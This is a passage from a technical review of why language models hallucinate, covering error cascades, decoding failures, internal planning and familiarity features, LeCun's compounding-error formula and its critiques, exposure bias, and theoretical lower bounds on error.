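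In longer factual writing, one false claim makes another more likely. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared claims that followed a false claim with claims that followed a true one, using only responses that contained both. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and in the 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely. Between these two models, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74 to 29 per cent, but in the larger model a claim that followed a false one was still false about half the time.

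Some of this pattern could arise because obscure details tend to appear together. To test whether one error helps cause the next, Chakrabarti compared the model's probability for each candidate word with a stronger model's, and made a word less likely when the gap between the two was unusually far from its average. Doing this only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second errors. However, the method uses information from the stronger model, so it doesn't show that the weaker one could have avoided the errors on its own.

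### When the right answer loses to a single token

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in which a model gave the right answer substantial probability but wrote something else. They tested 18 Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned (post-trained to follow requests). Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions with greedy decoding.

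The instruction-tuned models usually began their answer at the first token, so Yeom and colleagues measured the probabilities at that position. They listed the accepted names for each right answer and added up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin one. If the total was at least 0.2 but the final answer was wrong, they called the error a commitment failure. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination.

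In the instruction-tuned models, 16 to 47 per cent of hallucinations were commitment failures, and the share generally rose with the size of the model. The most striking example is a question whose answer is St Basil's Cathedral in Moscow:

| First token | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | 0.244 | St Basil's |
| C | 0.131 | St Basil's |
| St | 0.115 | St Basil's |
| Other accepted beginnings | 0.011 | St Basil's |
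| Mos | 0.312 | a different answer |

The tokens that can begin the right answer have a total probability of 0.501, but none of them has more than 0.244. Greedy decoding compares individual tokens, so it picks "Mos", which has 0.312. Sampling would begin with one of the accepted tokens half of the time and with "Mos" 31 per cent of the time. A program that added up the probabilities of the different spellings before choosing would pick St Basil's.

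All three methods use the same probabilities, so the error comes from how the program chooses an answer from the distribution. Fitting the data better would not fix it, because people do write the name in several ways. A different writing order might not help either. Unlike in the Hume example, a program that chose the most probable complete answer could still pick the one that begins with "Mos", because the alternative spellings would divide the probability of St Basil's.

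Researchers already knew of this problem from multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noted that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. If only one of them is among the options, the other takes probability away from it. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) illustrates this with a question where the right option, "whirlpool bath", gets less probability than "puddle".

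*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* uses decision theory to explain the problem. Choosing the most probable text is the best rule only if every other text counts as completely wrong, so that "Saint Basil's" is as bad a substitute for "St Basil's" as "Moscow" is. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead treats answers that are close in meaning as partly correct, and would favour St Basil's here.

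Errors like this are much rarer than the figure of 47 per cent suggests. That figure comes from Llama-3.1-70B, where 780 of 1,659 wrong answers were commitment failures. In 610 of those 780, the first token matched the right answer and the model went wrong later. For example, when the answer is Adam Smith, the model might write "Adam" and continue with "Levine". The first word did not force the error, because the model could still have completed the right answer. Most of the probability of "Adam" may also have come from Adam Levine from the start, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate these cases.

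The model chose a wrong first token in only the other 170 hallucinations, or 10.2 per cent of the total. This share ranged from 2.9 to 10.2 per cent across the nine instruction-tuned models.

Even these errors rarely resemble the St Basil's example. In the largest instruction-tuned models, nearly all of the right answer's probability was usually on one token. The wrong token typically had 1.45 times the right answer's total probability in Llama-3.1-70B, and 1.65 times in Qwen2.5-72B. Adding up the spellings makes no difference in such cases, because the distribution itself gives the wrong token more probability.

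Yeom and colleagues grouped the spellings before choosing. In the instruction-tuned models, this corrected 2.4 per cent of the wrong first tokens for Llama (about four of its 1,659 wrong answers) and 1.8 per cent for Qwen. In the base models, it corrected 5.7 per cent for Llama and 6.7 per cent for Qwen.

The paper's main text emphasizes split spellings more than its appendix supports. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable correct token averaged a probability of 0.26 when the model chose a wrong first token and 0.78 when it answered correctly. The appendix puts the total probability on the right answer at about 0.26 and 0.79 for the same two groups, so the model gave the right answer less probability when it failed. The main text instead describes the totals as equal but spread differently.

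Post-training appears to raise the probability that models assign to the wrong token in these first-token errors. The average rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, while in most base models it stayed close to 0.30. This is consistent with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found after post-training, and it is a change in the distribution, not in how the program selects tokens from it.

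The evidence covers only short answers. Yeom and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer in full sentences, but their accounts of the result conflict. The main text reports that the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the decisive point in hallucinated responses, while the appendix reports a value near zero.

### What the model computes before it writes

The bad-prefix claim assumes that a model chooses its opening without regard to how the sentence will end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking the model's internal activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept.

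When the model was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" instead, and earlier words changed to suit the new ending. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the next line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

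According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had expected to show that the model did not plan its rhymes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some.

Later studies find that models plan more over short distances than long ones. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they made "an" more likely than "a". The smallest models always wrote "a", and even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets.

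In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that the internal states of large models from three families held information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. When they replaced its internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, up to 63 per cent of its lines switched to that rhyme. In ordinary text, the internal states predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. *What's the plan?* (2026) used other measures and found some planning for rhymes and answers even in small models, and more after instruction tuning.

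A planned answer can still be false, so hallucination depends more on whether a model can detect that it lacks a fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that some features in Gemma 2 respond to familiar players, films, cities and songs, and others to unfamiliar ones. One is active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Strengthening the "unfamiliar" feature in the smallest chat model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar things. Strengthening the "familiar" feature made it invent facts about a made-up athlete. The effects were weaker in larger models. Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, so pretraining had already produced the signal the chat model used to refuse.

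Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". But when a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could not find a record of him. In the assistant, features that favour declining are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers made the assistant name a sport for Batkin, such as chess, by strengthening the features for known answers.

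The same suppression can also cause a hallucination without the researchers intervening. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Features for known names and answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, Claude declined to answer. But these experiments required changes much larger than normal activity would produce, so the features probably explain only part of the behaviour.

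In these examples, the first word separates an apology from an invented answer, but the model's choice between them depends on signals computed from the question before it writes anything. Xia and colleagues likewise found that two measurements available before the first token helped predict whether a model would fail to name a word. The models' stated confidence predicted this no better than chance.

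### How much of the claim survives

The bad-prefix claim is strongest for questions that take several steps to answer. A model that must answer such a question immediately can fail even if it would succeed by reasoning first. The claim also explains some of the falsehoods that follow an earlier one, but not why the first one occurred.

Early wrong words explain a much smaller share of errors on short factual questions. By Yeom and colleagues' measure, at most about a tenth of a model's wrong answers began with a wrong token while the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2. A better method of choosing words from the model's probabilities would have corrected very few of the wrong answers. The share could be higher on other tasks, because the measure leaves out cases where a model gives the right first word a probability below 0.2, as it might when it has to guess whether a number is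 prime.

When the model doesn't know the fact at all, it can reliably avoid an error only by abstaining. Whether it abstains depends on how well it detects that it doesn't know the fact and on what post-training has taught it to do in that case.

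## Whether errors compound as the text gets longer

According to the compounding claim, a model's small risk of picking a wrong token builds up over the thousands of tokens in a long text, until a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. The best-known version is a formula from the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

### LeCun's formula

In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defined *e* as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

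*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1 per cent, this probability halves about every 69 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. An answer of 500 tokens would be correct only 0.7 per cent of the time. To be correct 90 per cent of the time, it could have an error rate of no more than about one token in 4,700.

LeCun also used the argument to explain hallucination in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He called independence "a very strong assumption" but still concluded that the drift is exponential. Fridman asked whether the truth might exert a gravitational pull, since the training data presumably contain a lot of it. LeCun answered that developers can train a model on perhaps 80 per cent of the questions people ask, but that nearly all possible prompts lie outside its training. This is a separate argument about unusual questions, and it would apply to one-word answers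 as much as to long ones.

LeCun has stood by the formula since. In slides for a talk at New York University, LeCun (2025) again called autoregressive models "doomed" and, as quoted by PPC Land, described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, states that the errors of autoregressive models "diverge exponentially with prediction length". The paper's source for this claim is the Harvard lecture, so the claim adds no measurements.

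### LeCun's alternative

LeCun's proposed redesign separates working out an answer from putting it into words. In the interview, he described a system that first forms an abstract representation of an answer. A second network scores how well this representation fits the question, and the system adjusts the representation until the score stops improving. The system then turns the result into text, using a decoder that LeCun said could be very simple and autoregressive. With such a decoder, the system would still write one token at a time, but it would settle the content first.

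The central part for planning actions is a world model, which LeCun defined in an April lecture as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). To plan several steps ahead, the system has to use each prediction as the starting point for the next. His slides for the lecture describe the world model as "applied auto-regressively in representation space" (LeCun, 2026).

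Errors could therefore build up in this design too. LeCun argues in its favor that it predicts fewer, more abstract steps and can revise a plan before acting on it. In the interview, he gave the example of a trip from New York to Paris. Nobody can plan every muscle movement in advance, so the traveler makes a rough plan and revises it on the way. Replanning is a way to recover from errors, which the formula rules out for language models.

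In September 2026, LeCun was still arguing for world models and advised an audience of computer vision researchers to stop working on language models, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese transcript. He also said that a network does no reasoning as it produces a token, and that language models make up for this by writing far more tokens than the answer needs. By his formula, those extra tokens should make a correct answer less likely.

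### A constant and independent error rate

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers. The formula depends on the first two even if a single wrong token ruins the whole text.

By the chain rule, the probability that a text has no wrong token is exactly

(1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × … × (1 − *e*ₙ)

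where *e*ₜ is the chance that token *t* is wrong when all the tokens before it are right. This holds whether or not errors are independent. If every *e*ₜ is 1 per cent, the product shrinks towards zero, as LeCun says. But if the error rate falls fast enough from one token to the next, the product levels off above zero, and some texts stay correct however long they get.

The error rate probably varies from word to word. After "Adam Kalai was born on the third of", any month is grammatical but the correct one is hard to predict, whereas many other words in a text are nearly certain. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide tokens into a few key ones, with a high error rate, and the rest, whose error rate approaches zero as the context grows. If a text has ten key tokens, each with a 10 per cent chance of error, and the other tokens are always right,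 the whole text has a 35 per cent chance of being correct, however long it is.

The weak point in Arbuzov and colleagues' argument is the assumption that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text and may even stop growing. The main measurement they cite is that about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays fixed, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the chance that the whole text is correct falls exponentially. A text of 500 tokens would have 45 key tokens and a 0.9 per cent chance of being correct. Whether this happens probably depends on the kind of text. A long explanation of one fact may need only a few correct choices, while a biography adds new facts in every paragraph. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on the same test.

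Errors also cluster, so more texts are free of them than the formula predicts. Suppose that 1 per cent of all tokens are wrong, but half of the texts are about familiar topics and contain no errors, while the other half are about obscure topics and have an error rate of 2 per cent. At 500 tokens, about 50 per cent of the texts are correct, compared with 0.7 per cent if every text had the same rate. Errors also cluster if one mistake leads to others. If the overall rate is still 1 per cent but errors come in runs of ten, a new run starts about once in 1,000 tokens, and about 61 per cent of 500-token texts have no errors. The texts that do have errors, though, contain more of them.

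Any writer who sometimes makes mistakes is less likely to get a long text entirely right than a short one. If each statement in a biography has an independent 5 per cent chance of being false, 36 per cent of biographies with 20 statements are fully correct, and 13 per cent of those with 40. The same would be true of a person writing from memory or a program that produced the whole page at once, so this decline is not specific to writing from left to right. Errors would compound in a stronger sense if what the model had already written made its later statements less reliable.

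### Recovery

Reasoning models break the third assumption most obviously, because they can reject a wrong step and try again. Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track after an error.

Suppose that a model that is on track has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each token, and that one that is off track has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. In the long run, the two kinds of move must balance. If *q* is the share of time on track, then 0.01 × *q* = 0.1 × (1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 91 per cent. After *n* tokens, the probability of being on track is

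0.909 + 0.091 × 0.89ⁿ

This is very different from the probability of never having gone off track, which still follows LeCun's formula:

| Tokens | On track at the end | Never off track |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | 90.4% |
| 69 | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 90.9% | 0.7% |

For a mathematics problem with a single final answer, the middle column is the relevant one, because mistakes the model later corrects don't matter. For a biography, the last column matters more. If the model wrongly writes that Bo was born in July but gets the rest of Bo's life right, the biography still contains a false statement. Even if the model explicitly corrects the error, the reader has already seen it, unless the correction happens in hidden reasoning before the final text.

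The result also depends heavily on the recovery rate. If the model in the example had only a 1 per cent chance of recovering at each token, it would be on track half the time in the long run. At 0.1 per cent, it would be on track 9 per cent of the time. The experiments on planted errors and failed solutions show that real models recover and that training can improve recovery, but they don't measure the rate per token that this calculation needs.

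Miranda expects the biggest difference when an outside program checks each step, such as Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. If a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, all the steps are right about 0.003 per cent of the time without checking. If the checker rejects every wrong step and the model has three independent attempts at each, the figure rises to 90 per cent. The model writes from left to right in both cases. No such checker exists for a birthday that is missing from the training data, but a search of reliable records could serve the same purpose.

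### Success measured against length

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the formula directly. They gave five models tasks in which the same simple operation has to be repeated *N* times. The models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 (Pro and Flash), and they had no access to calculators or other tools. There were three tasks:

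- replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet
- adding two numbers with many digits
- multiplying strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics that follow a short multiplication table

An answer counted as correct only if every part of it was right. Hou and colleagues used 100 problems for most lengths. Not every model did every task, and the tests produced 19 curves of success against length.

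None of the curves fitted a constant, independent error rate. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short problems and then fell much faster than the formula allows. The length at which it collapsed ranged from 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and task. Hou and colleagues describe the pattern with

*P*(correct) = exp(−β₀ × *N* × α^(*N*−1))

Here β₀ is the error rate at the shortest length, and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each additional step. When α = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of α were between 1.003 and 1.10. Even values this close to 1 have a large effect when raised to a high power. For example, with β₀ = 0.00001 and α = 1.05, the success rate is 99.5 per cent at 50 steps, 88 per cent at 100 and 12 per cent at 150. If the error rate had stayed at its 50-step level, the success rate at 150 steps would be 98 per cent.

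LeCun's formula, if fitted to the whole curve, therefore underestimates how often short answers are correct on these tasks and overestimates how often long ones are. This particular replacement is not well established either, because three other curves with a sudden drop fitted about as well. The drop occurs in nearly the same place in all four curves.

Hou and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. But their formula has one error rate for each total length, so it doesn't show whether mistakes are more common near the end of an answer. A longer problem could make every step harder, including the first, because the model has to keep its place in a longer input. In the letter task, the correct output at each position depends only on the letter in the prompt, so one wrong replacement is no reason to expect the next one to be wrong.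 But if the model loses its place, that could shift every letter that follows. The models also received ten problems in each prompt, so they wrote much more than *N* steps in a single reply.

These models can take in about 100,000 tokens or more, and the collapse came far below that length, so running out of room does not explain it. Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The tasks show that models are unreliable at long, exact procedures without tools. This is only indirectly relevant to invented birthdays, because the prompt contains everything needed for the answer.

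### Prefixes that the model wrote itself

A difference between training and generation gives a more specific reason to expect errors to compound. During pretraining, the model always predicts the next token from a prefix of real text. When it generates text, the prefix contains its own tokens, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Arbuzov and colleagues credit Samy Bengio and others with formalizing it in 2015.

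Exposure bias could make errors more frequent after the first one, because the model is then continuing a kind of text it was not trained on. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes this mechanism, but its analysis of whole texts rules out recovery by assuming that later tokens can never bring an output closer to the reference text.

The theory behind exposure bias comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of a good driver who never leaves the road. If the program drifts off the road, it has no examples of how to get back. Suppose its actions differ from the driver's at 0.1 per cent of the steps in the recordings, and each trip has 100 steps. If a mistake affected only its own step, the program would average 0.1 bad steps per trip. But if one mistake can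 ruin the rest of the trip, the average could be as high as 0.001 × 100 × 100 = 10. Doubling the length of the trip would quadruple this limit.

One remedy is to let the program drive and ask the expert what to do in the situations it gets into. How well this works depends on recoverability, which is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert then takes over. A wrong word in a text would often do little harm by this measure, because a perfect writer could correct it in the next sentence. However, ordinary pretraining uses finished texts, so there is no expert to ask.

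Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can avoid compounding errors if it uses log loss. The older analysis counts disagreements with the expert at individual steps. Minimizing log loss instead selects the model that gives the whole training texts the highest probability (maximum likelihood). This makes the model's distribution over whole texts close to the source's, so the two can't differ greatly in how often a text goes wrong halfway through.

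### A bound without length in it

Foster and colleagues measure closeness by Hellinger distance. For each possible text, the difference between the square roots of its probabilities under the two distributions is squared. The sum of these squares over all texts is the squared distance, *D*². It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no texts in common.

Between a coin that lands heads 50 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, *D*² is about 0.01 and *D* is about 0.1. The probability of any event differs by at most *D* between two distributions. So if the source never writes a falsehood, the probability that a text written by the model contains one is at most *D*.

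Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the bound as

*D*² ≤ 2 × log(|Π|/δ) / *n*

The length of the texts does not appear in this formula. *n* is the number of training texts, not tokens, |Π| is the number of candidate models that training can choose from, and δ is the probability that an unlucky sample of training texts makes the bound fail.

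An example with coins shows how the effects of length can cancel out. Every text records *H* flips of the same coin, whose chance of heads is close to one half. A program estimates this chance from the *n* × *H* flips in *n* texts, with an average squared error of about 1/(4*nH*). For a coin this close to fair, the squared error is roughly the squared Hellinger distance for one flip, and the *H* squared distances in a whole text add up to about 1/(4*n*). Longer texts give small errors more chances to accumulate, but they also contain more data, which makes each error smaller. With 100 training texts, *D*² is about 0.0025 whether each text has ten flips or 10,000.

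The example works only because the program uses one estimate for every position. If each position had its own chance of heads, the program would have only *n* flips to make each estimate, and *D*² would be about *H*/(4*n*), which grows with length. Foster and colleagues therefore require what they call parameter sharing. Language models largely meet this requirement because the same network predicts every token.

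The other main requirement is that one of the candidate models matches the source exactly. The guarantee also applies to a single score for each text, such as 1 if it contains no falsehoods and 0 if it does, so the number of false statements per text can still grow with length.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, programs trained this way did as well on long runs as on short ones, or slightly better. Simplified tests with text-generating transformers gave a similar result, although Foster and colleagues describe it as "more nuanced".

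### Why the bound still allows invented birthdays

A bound that shrinks as training texts accumulate is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that base models will make errors about arbitrary facts. This is because the bound also depends on the logarithm of |Π|, the number of candidate models. If any of 1,000 people could have been born on any of 365 days, the candidates must include a model for every possible list of birthdays. There are 365¹⁰⁰⁰ such lists, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 5,900.

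With 1,000 training texts, the bound on *D*² is then at least 11.8, which guarantees nothing because *D*² can never be more than 2. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10 per cent, the bound has to be at most 0.01, which takes about 1.2 million texts, or 1,200 for each person.

A program that memorizes birthdays would need far fewer, so the bound is very loose here. But the program still needs the data. If each training text gives the birthday of one person picked at random, about 37 per cent of the people never appear in 1,000 texts, and about 5 per cent never appear in 3,000. A model that has to give dates for them will nearly always be wrong. Writing each birthday in a sentence of 50 words instead of five characters doesn't change this, because the longer sentence contains no more information about the date.

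Learning a pattern such as spelling requires far fewer candidate models than learning a list of unrelated facts, so the bound can be small even for long texts. Exposure bias alone is therefore not enough to make errors compound, at least when the candidates include a perfect model and there is enough data to find it.

### When no candidate matches the source

Real networks probably can't reproduce the distribution of all human text exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that under this kind of mismatch, called misspecification, minimizing log loss can select a model whose errors grow with the length of the text, even when a much better model was available.

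For example, suppose a source writes texts that start with a label, "ordinary" or "odd", followed by coin flips. The coin is fair in the 99 per cent of texts that are ordinary, and lands heads 90 per cent of the time in the 1 per cent that are odd. Developers must choose between two models, both of which write the labels in the right proportions. The *fair model* uses a fair coin after either label, so it is exactly right about ordinary texts and badly wrong about odd ones. The *tilted model* is exactly right about odd texts, but its coin lands heads 54 per cent of the time in ordinary ones.

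Compared with a perfect model, the fair model has an extra log loss of 0.0037 per flip, averaged over all texts. The tilted model's extra loss is only 0.0032. With enough data, training on log loss therefore selects the tilted model, at any length. The squared Hellinger distances from the source give a different ranking:

| Flips per text | Fair model | Tilted model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
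| 100 | 0.020 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 1.09 |

The fair model's distance stops growing because the model is wrong about only 1 per cent of texts, and the amount each text can add to the distance is capped. Log loss has no cap. Each additional flip in an odd text adds to the fair model's loss, so in log loss a few odd texts outweigh the small errors that the tilted model makes everywhere else. Those small errors add up over a long text. Of the source's ordinary texts of 1,000 flips, 89 per cent have fewer than 520 heads, compared with 10 per cent of the tilted model's.

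Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. If the best candidate has a squared distance of at most ε², the one that log loss selects can have a squared distance that grows in proportion to ε² × *H*, where *H* is the length of the text, up to roughly its maximum. They call the ratio of the selected candidate's squared distance to the best candidate's the approximation factor. In the example, it rises from 1.2 at ten flips to about 55 at 1,000. The factor can be infinite if some candidates give zero probability to texts that the source produces.

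Replacing log loss with another next-token loss would not solve the problem, because the worst-case approximation factor grows at least in proportion to *H* for any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token. Rohatgi and colleagues found a modified log loss that comes close to this limit, but it requires the source's next-token probabilities. These are available when a small model learns to imitate a larger one, but not when the source is human writing.

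The ρ-estimator keeps the factor constant at any length, so the training texts contain enough information to avoid compounding. But it requires a nested search that compares each candidate with its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks. For a simple class of autoregressive models, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant, under a standard cryptographic assumption. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to about *H*/*K* for any fixed number *K*, but it needs more computation as *K* grows.

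In these cases, the training objective causes the error. The fair and tilted models both write from left to right, but only the tilted model's error grows. Changing the order in which the tilted model writes would not help, because its distribution would still contain too many heads. Developers who used maximum likelihood to train a program that writes all the flips at once would face the same choice between a fair and a tilted distribution.

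The factor of *H* is also a worst case. Log loss avoids the problem if the best candidate is close to the source in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that becomes very large when a model makes some real texts far less probable than the source does. The fair model is far from the source by this measure, because after the label "odd" it makes a typical run of 100 flips about 10¹⁶ times less probable than the source does. Rohatgi and colleagues consider misspecification plausible in language models, because a network of limited capacity has to represent text from the whole internet. Their theorems don't establish how much it contributes to errors in practice, which depends on how badly the best available network fails on its rarest texts.

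## What architecture and training method add

A model can write falsehoods even if its training data or prompt contains everything it needs for a true answer. Sometimes the network's architecture can't represent the pattern behind the right answers (approximation error), and sometimes it can, but training doesn't find the right parameters (optimization error). Invented birthdays are usually a third kind of mistake, estimation error, which comes from having too little data. More data reduces estimation error, but the other two can persist however much text developers collect.

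### The lowest error rate a design allows

Kalai and colleagues measure the limits of a design with the "Is it valid?" test, which turns a language model into a classifier by comparing its probabilities with a threshold. Let G be the set of all classifiers that one design can produce in this way, with every possible setting of its parameters and every threshold. If *f*(*x*) is the correct label of a test item *x*, then

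opt(G) = min over *g* in G of Pr[*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)]

This is the share of items that the best classifier in the set labels wrongly. A trained model cannot do better than the best classifier its design allows, so opt(G) can replace errᵢᵢᵥ in the general bound:

err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

Here max|V_c| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of errors.

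opt(G) is the minimum over all settings of the parameters, including settings that no training run would find. For birthdays, a large enough network has some setting that stores every date correctly, so opt(G) is zero. The model still makes errors because the data are not enough to identify that setting. A large opt(G) therefore indicates that the network's design is causing errors, while errors that occur when opt(G) is near zero must have another cause.

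For questions that have one correct answer among *C* options and don't allow abstention, the calibration term disappears:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × opt(G)

In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues prove this by picking the threshold at random between 0 and 1. A response with a probability of 0.7 then has a 70 per cent chance of exceeding it. Suppose a model answers four-option questions wrongly 30 per cent of the time. On average, its classifier rejects the correct answer 30 per cent of the time. It accepts a random wrong option 10 per cent of the time, because the three wrong options share 30 per cent of the probability. Half the test items are correct answers and half are wrong options, so the classifier's average error rate is 20 per cent. At least one threshold must do as well as the average, so opt(G) is at most 20 per cent. Therefore, if the best classifier of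 a design mislabels 20 per cent of the items, every model with that design gets at least 30 per cent of the questions wrong.

### A model that sees only two words

Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, were the dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s. Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The only possible completions are "her mind" and "his mind".

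Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model gives "her" the same probability, *q*, after either one. The model is wrong with probability 1 − *q* after the prompt about the woman and *q* after the prompt about the man, so its average error rate is 1/2 for any *q*.

The theorem gives the same figure. A classifier based on a trigram model must give "her mind" the same label after both prompts, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of "his mind", so opt(G) is 1/2. With two options, the lower bound is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

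More data would only give the model a better estimate of *q*, and a different training objective could change *q* but not the average. Writing backwards would not help either. A trigram model that predicts each word from the two after it would have only "lost it" as context when it reached the start of the sentence, so it could not match "She" to "her".

A model of this type would need to use the eight previous words to reach the pronoun. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10³² possible eight-word sequences, far too many to learn separately, so the design has to change. A transformer processes the whole prompt and learns which earlier words matter, so it can represent this pattern easily.

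### Letters hidden inside tokens

Kalai and colleagues also attribute the wrong letter counts for DEEPSEEK to a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 receives the name as four tokens rather than as letters, so to count correctly it must have learned which letters each token contains. Meta AI's chatbot and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

V3's miscount is a less clear case of poor design than the trigram model. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, with the same tokens. R1 spelled the name out and counted correctly, so the network can evidently work out which letters a token contains. The prompt for V3 also asked for the number with no commentary, so V3 had to recall the letters of four tokens and add up the Ds before writing its first token. R1 could do this one letter at a time.

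A network that read single letters would not need to remember how tokens are spelled. Training a model to reason before it answers also works, and doesn't require a new network. More examples of spelled-out words might help, since the vocabulary is finite, but a model that has to answer at once would still need to count the letters internally. Kalai and colleagues note that searching the web may not help with this kind of miscalculation. They also consider whether the model fails because the question is unlike anything in its training data, but given DeepSeek-R1's success, they think the poor model matters more.

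### Invented publications

Invented references are a puzzle for the theory of rare facts, because authors publicize their work and few titles should be singletons. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. It is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. None of the chatbots searched the web:

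| Model | Title it gave | University and year it gave |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |

GPT-4o named the right university and missed the year by one, so it had probably learned something about the dissertation. R1 counts letters well because it can work out the answer from the prompt, but reasoning cannot produce a title that the model fails to recall.

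These errors don't contradict the lower bound, because a low singleton rate lowers the bound but doesn't limit the actual error rate. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to the way a neural network stores titles and describe this as approximation error, but they do not test this explanation.

The label fits only if the network lacks room for the titles and everything else it has to store, as in Guo and Li's theory of limited memory. If the network has room, some setting of its parameters would hold them all, and training has failed to find it. The model may also have stored a title but be unable to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is the main bottleneck when models answer factual questions from memory.

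Looking up titles in a database would remove most of these errors, whichever of the three explanations is correct. Repeating each title more often in the training data might help the model remember it, but titles are already repeated more often than many facts. A training objective that rewards abstention could stop the model from inventing a title, though it would not supply the right one.

### Encrypted messages

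For some questions, no efficient program can find the answer even though the data determine it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two people who exchange messages encrypted with a secret key. The training data are questions of the form "What is the decryption of *h*?", each paired with the correct message, and every message is equally likely.

If the encryption is secure, no efficient classifier without the key can tell a correct decryption from a random message much better than by flipping a coin. Kalai and colleagues say that a classifier β-breaks the system if it mislabels at most (1 − β)/2 of the items. A value of β = 0 corresponds to coin flipping and β = 1 to perfect classification. If a model's classifier does not β-break the system, the model writes a false decryption with probability at least

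1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

where |M| is the number of possible messages. With a million possible messages, β = 0.01 and δ = 0, the model is wrong at least 99 per cent of the time, to the nearest per cent.

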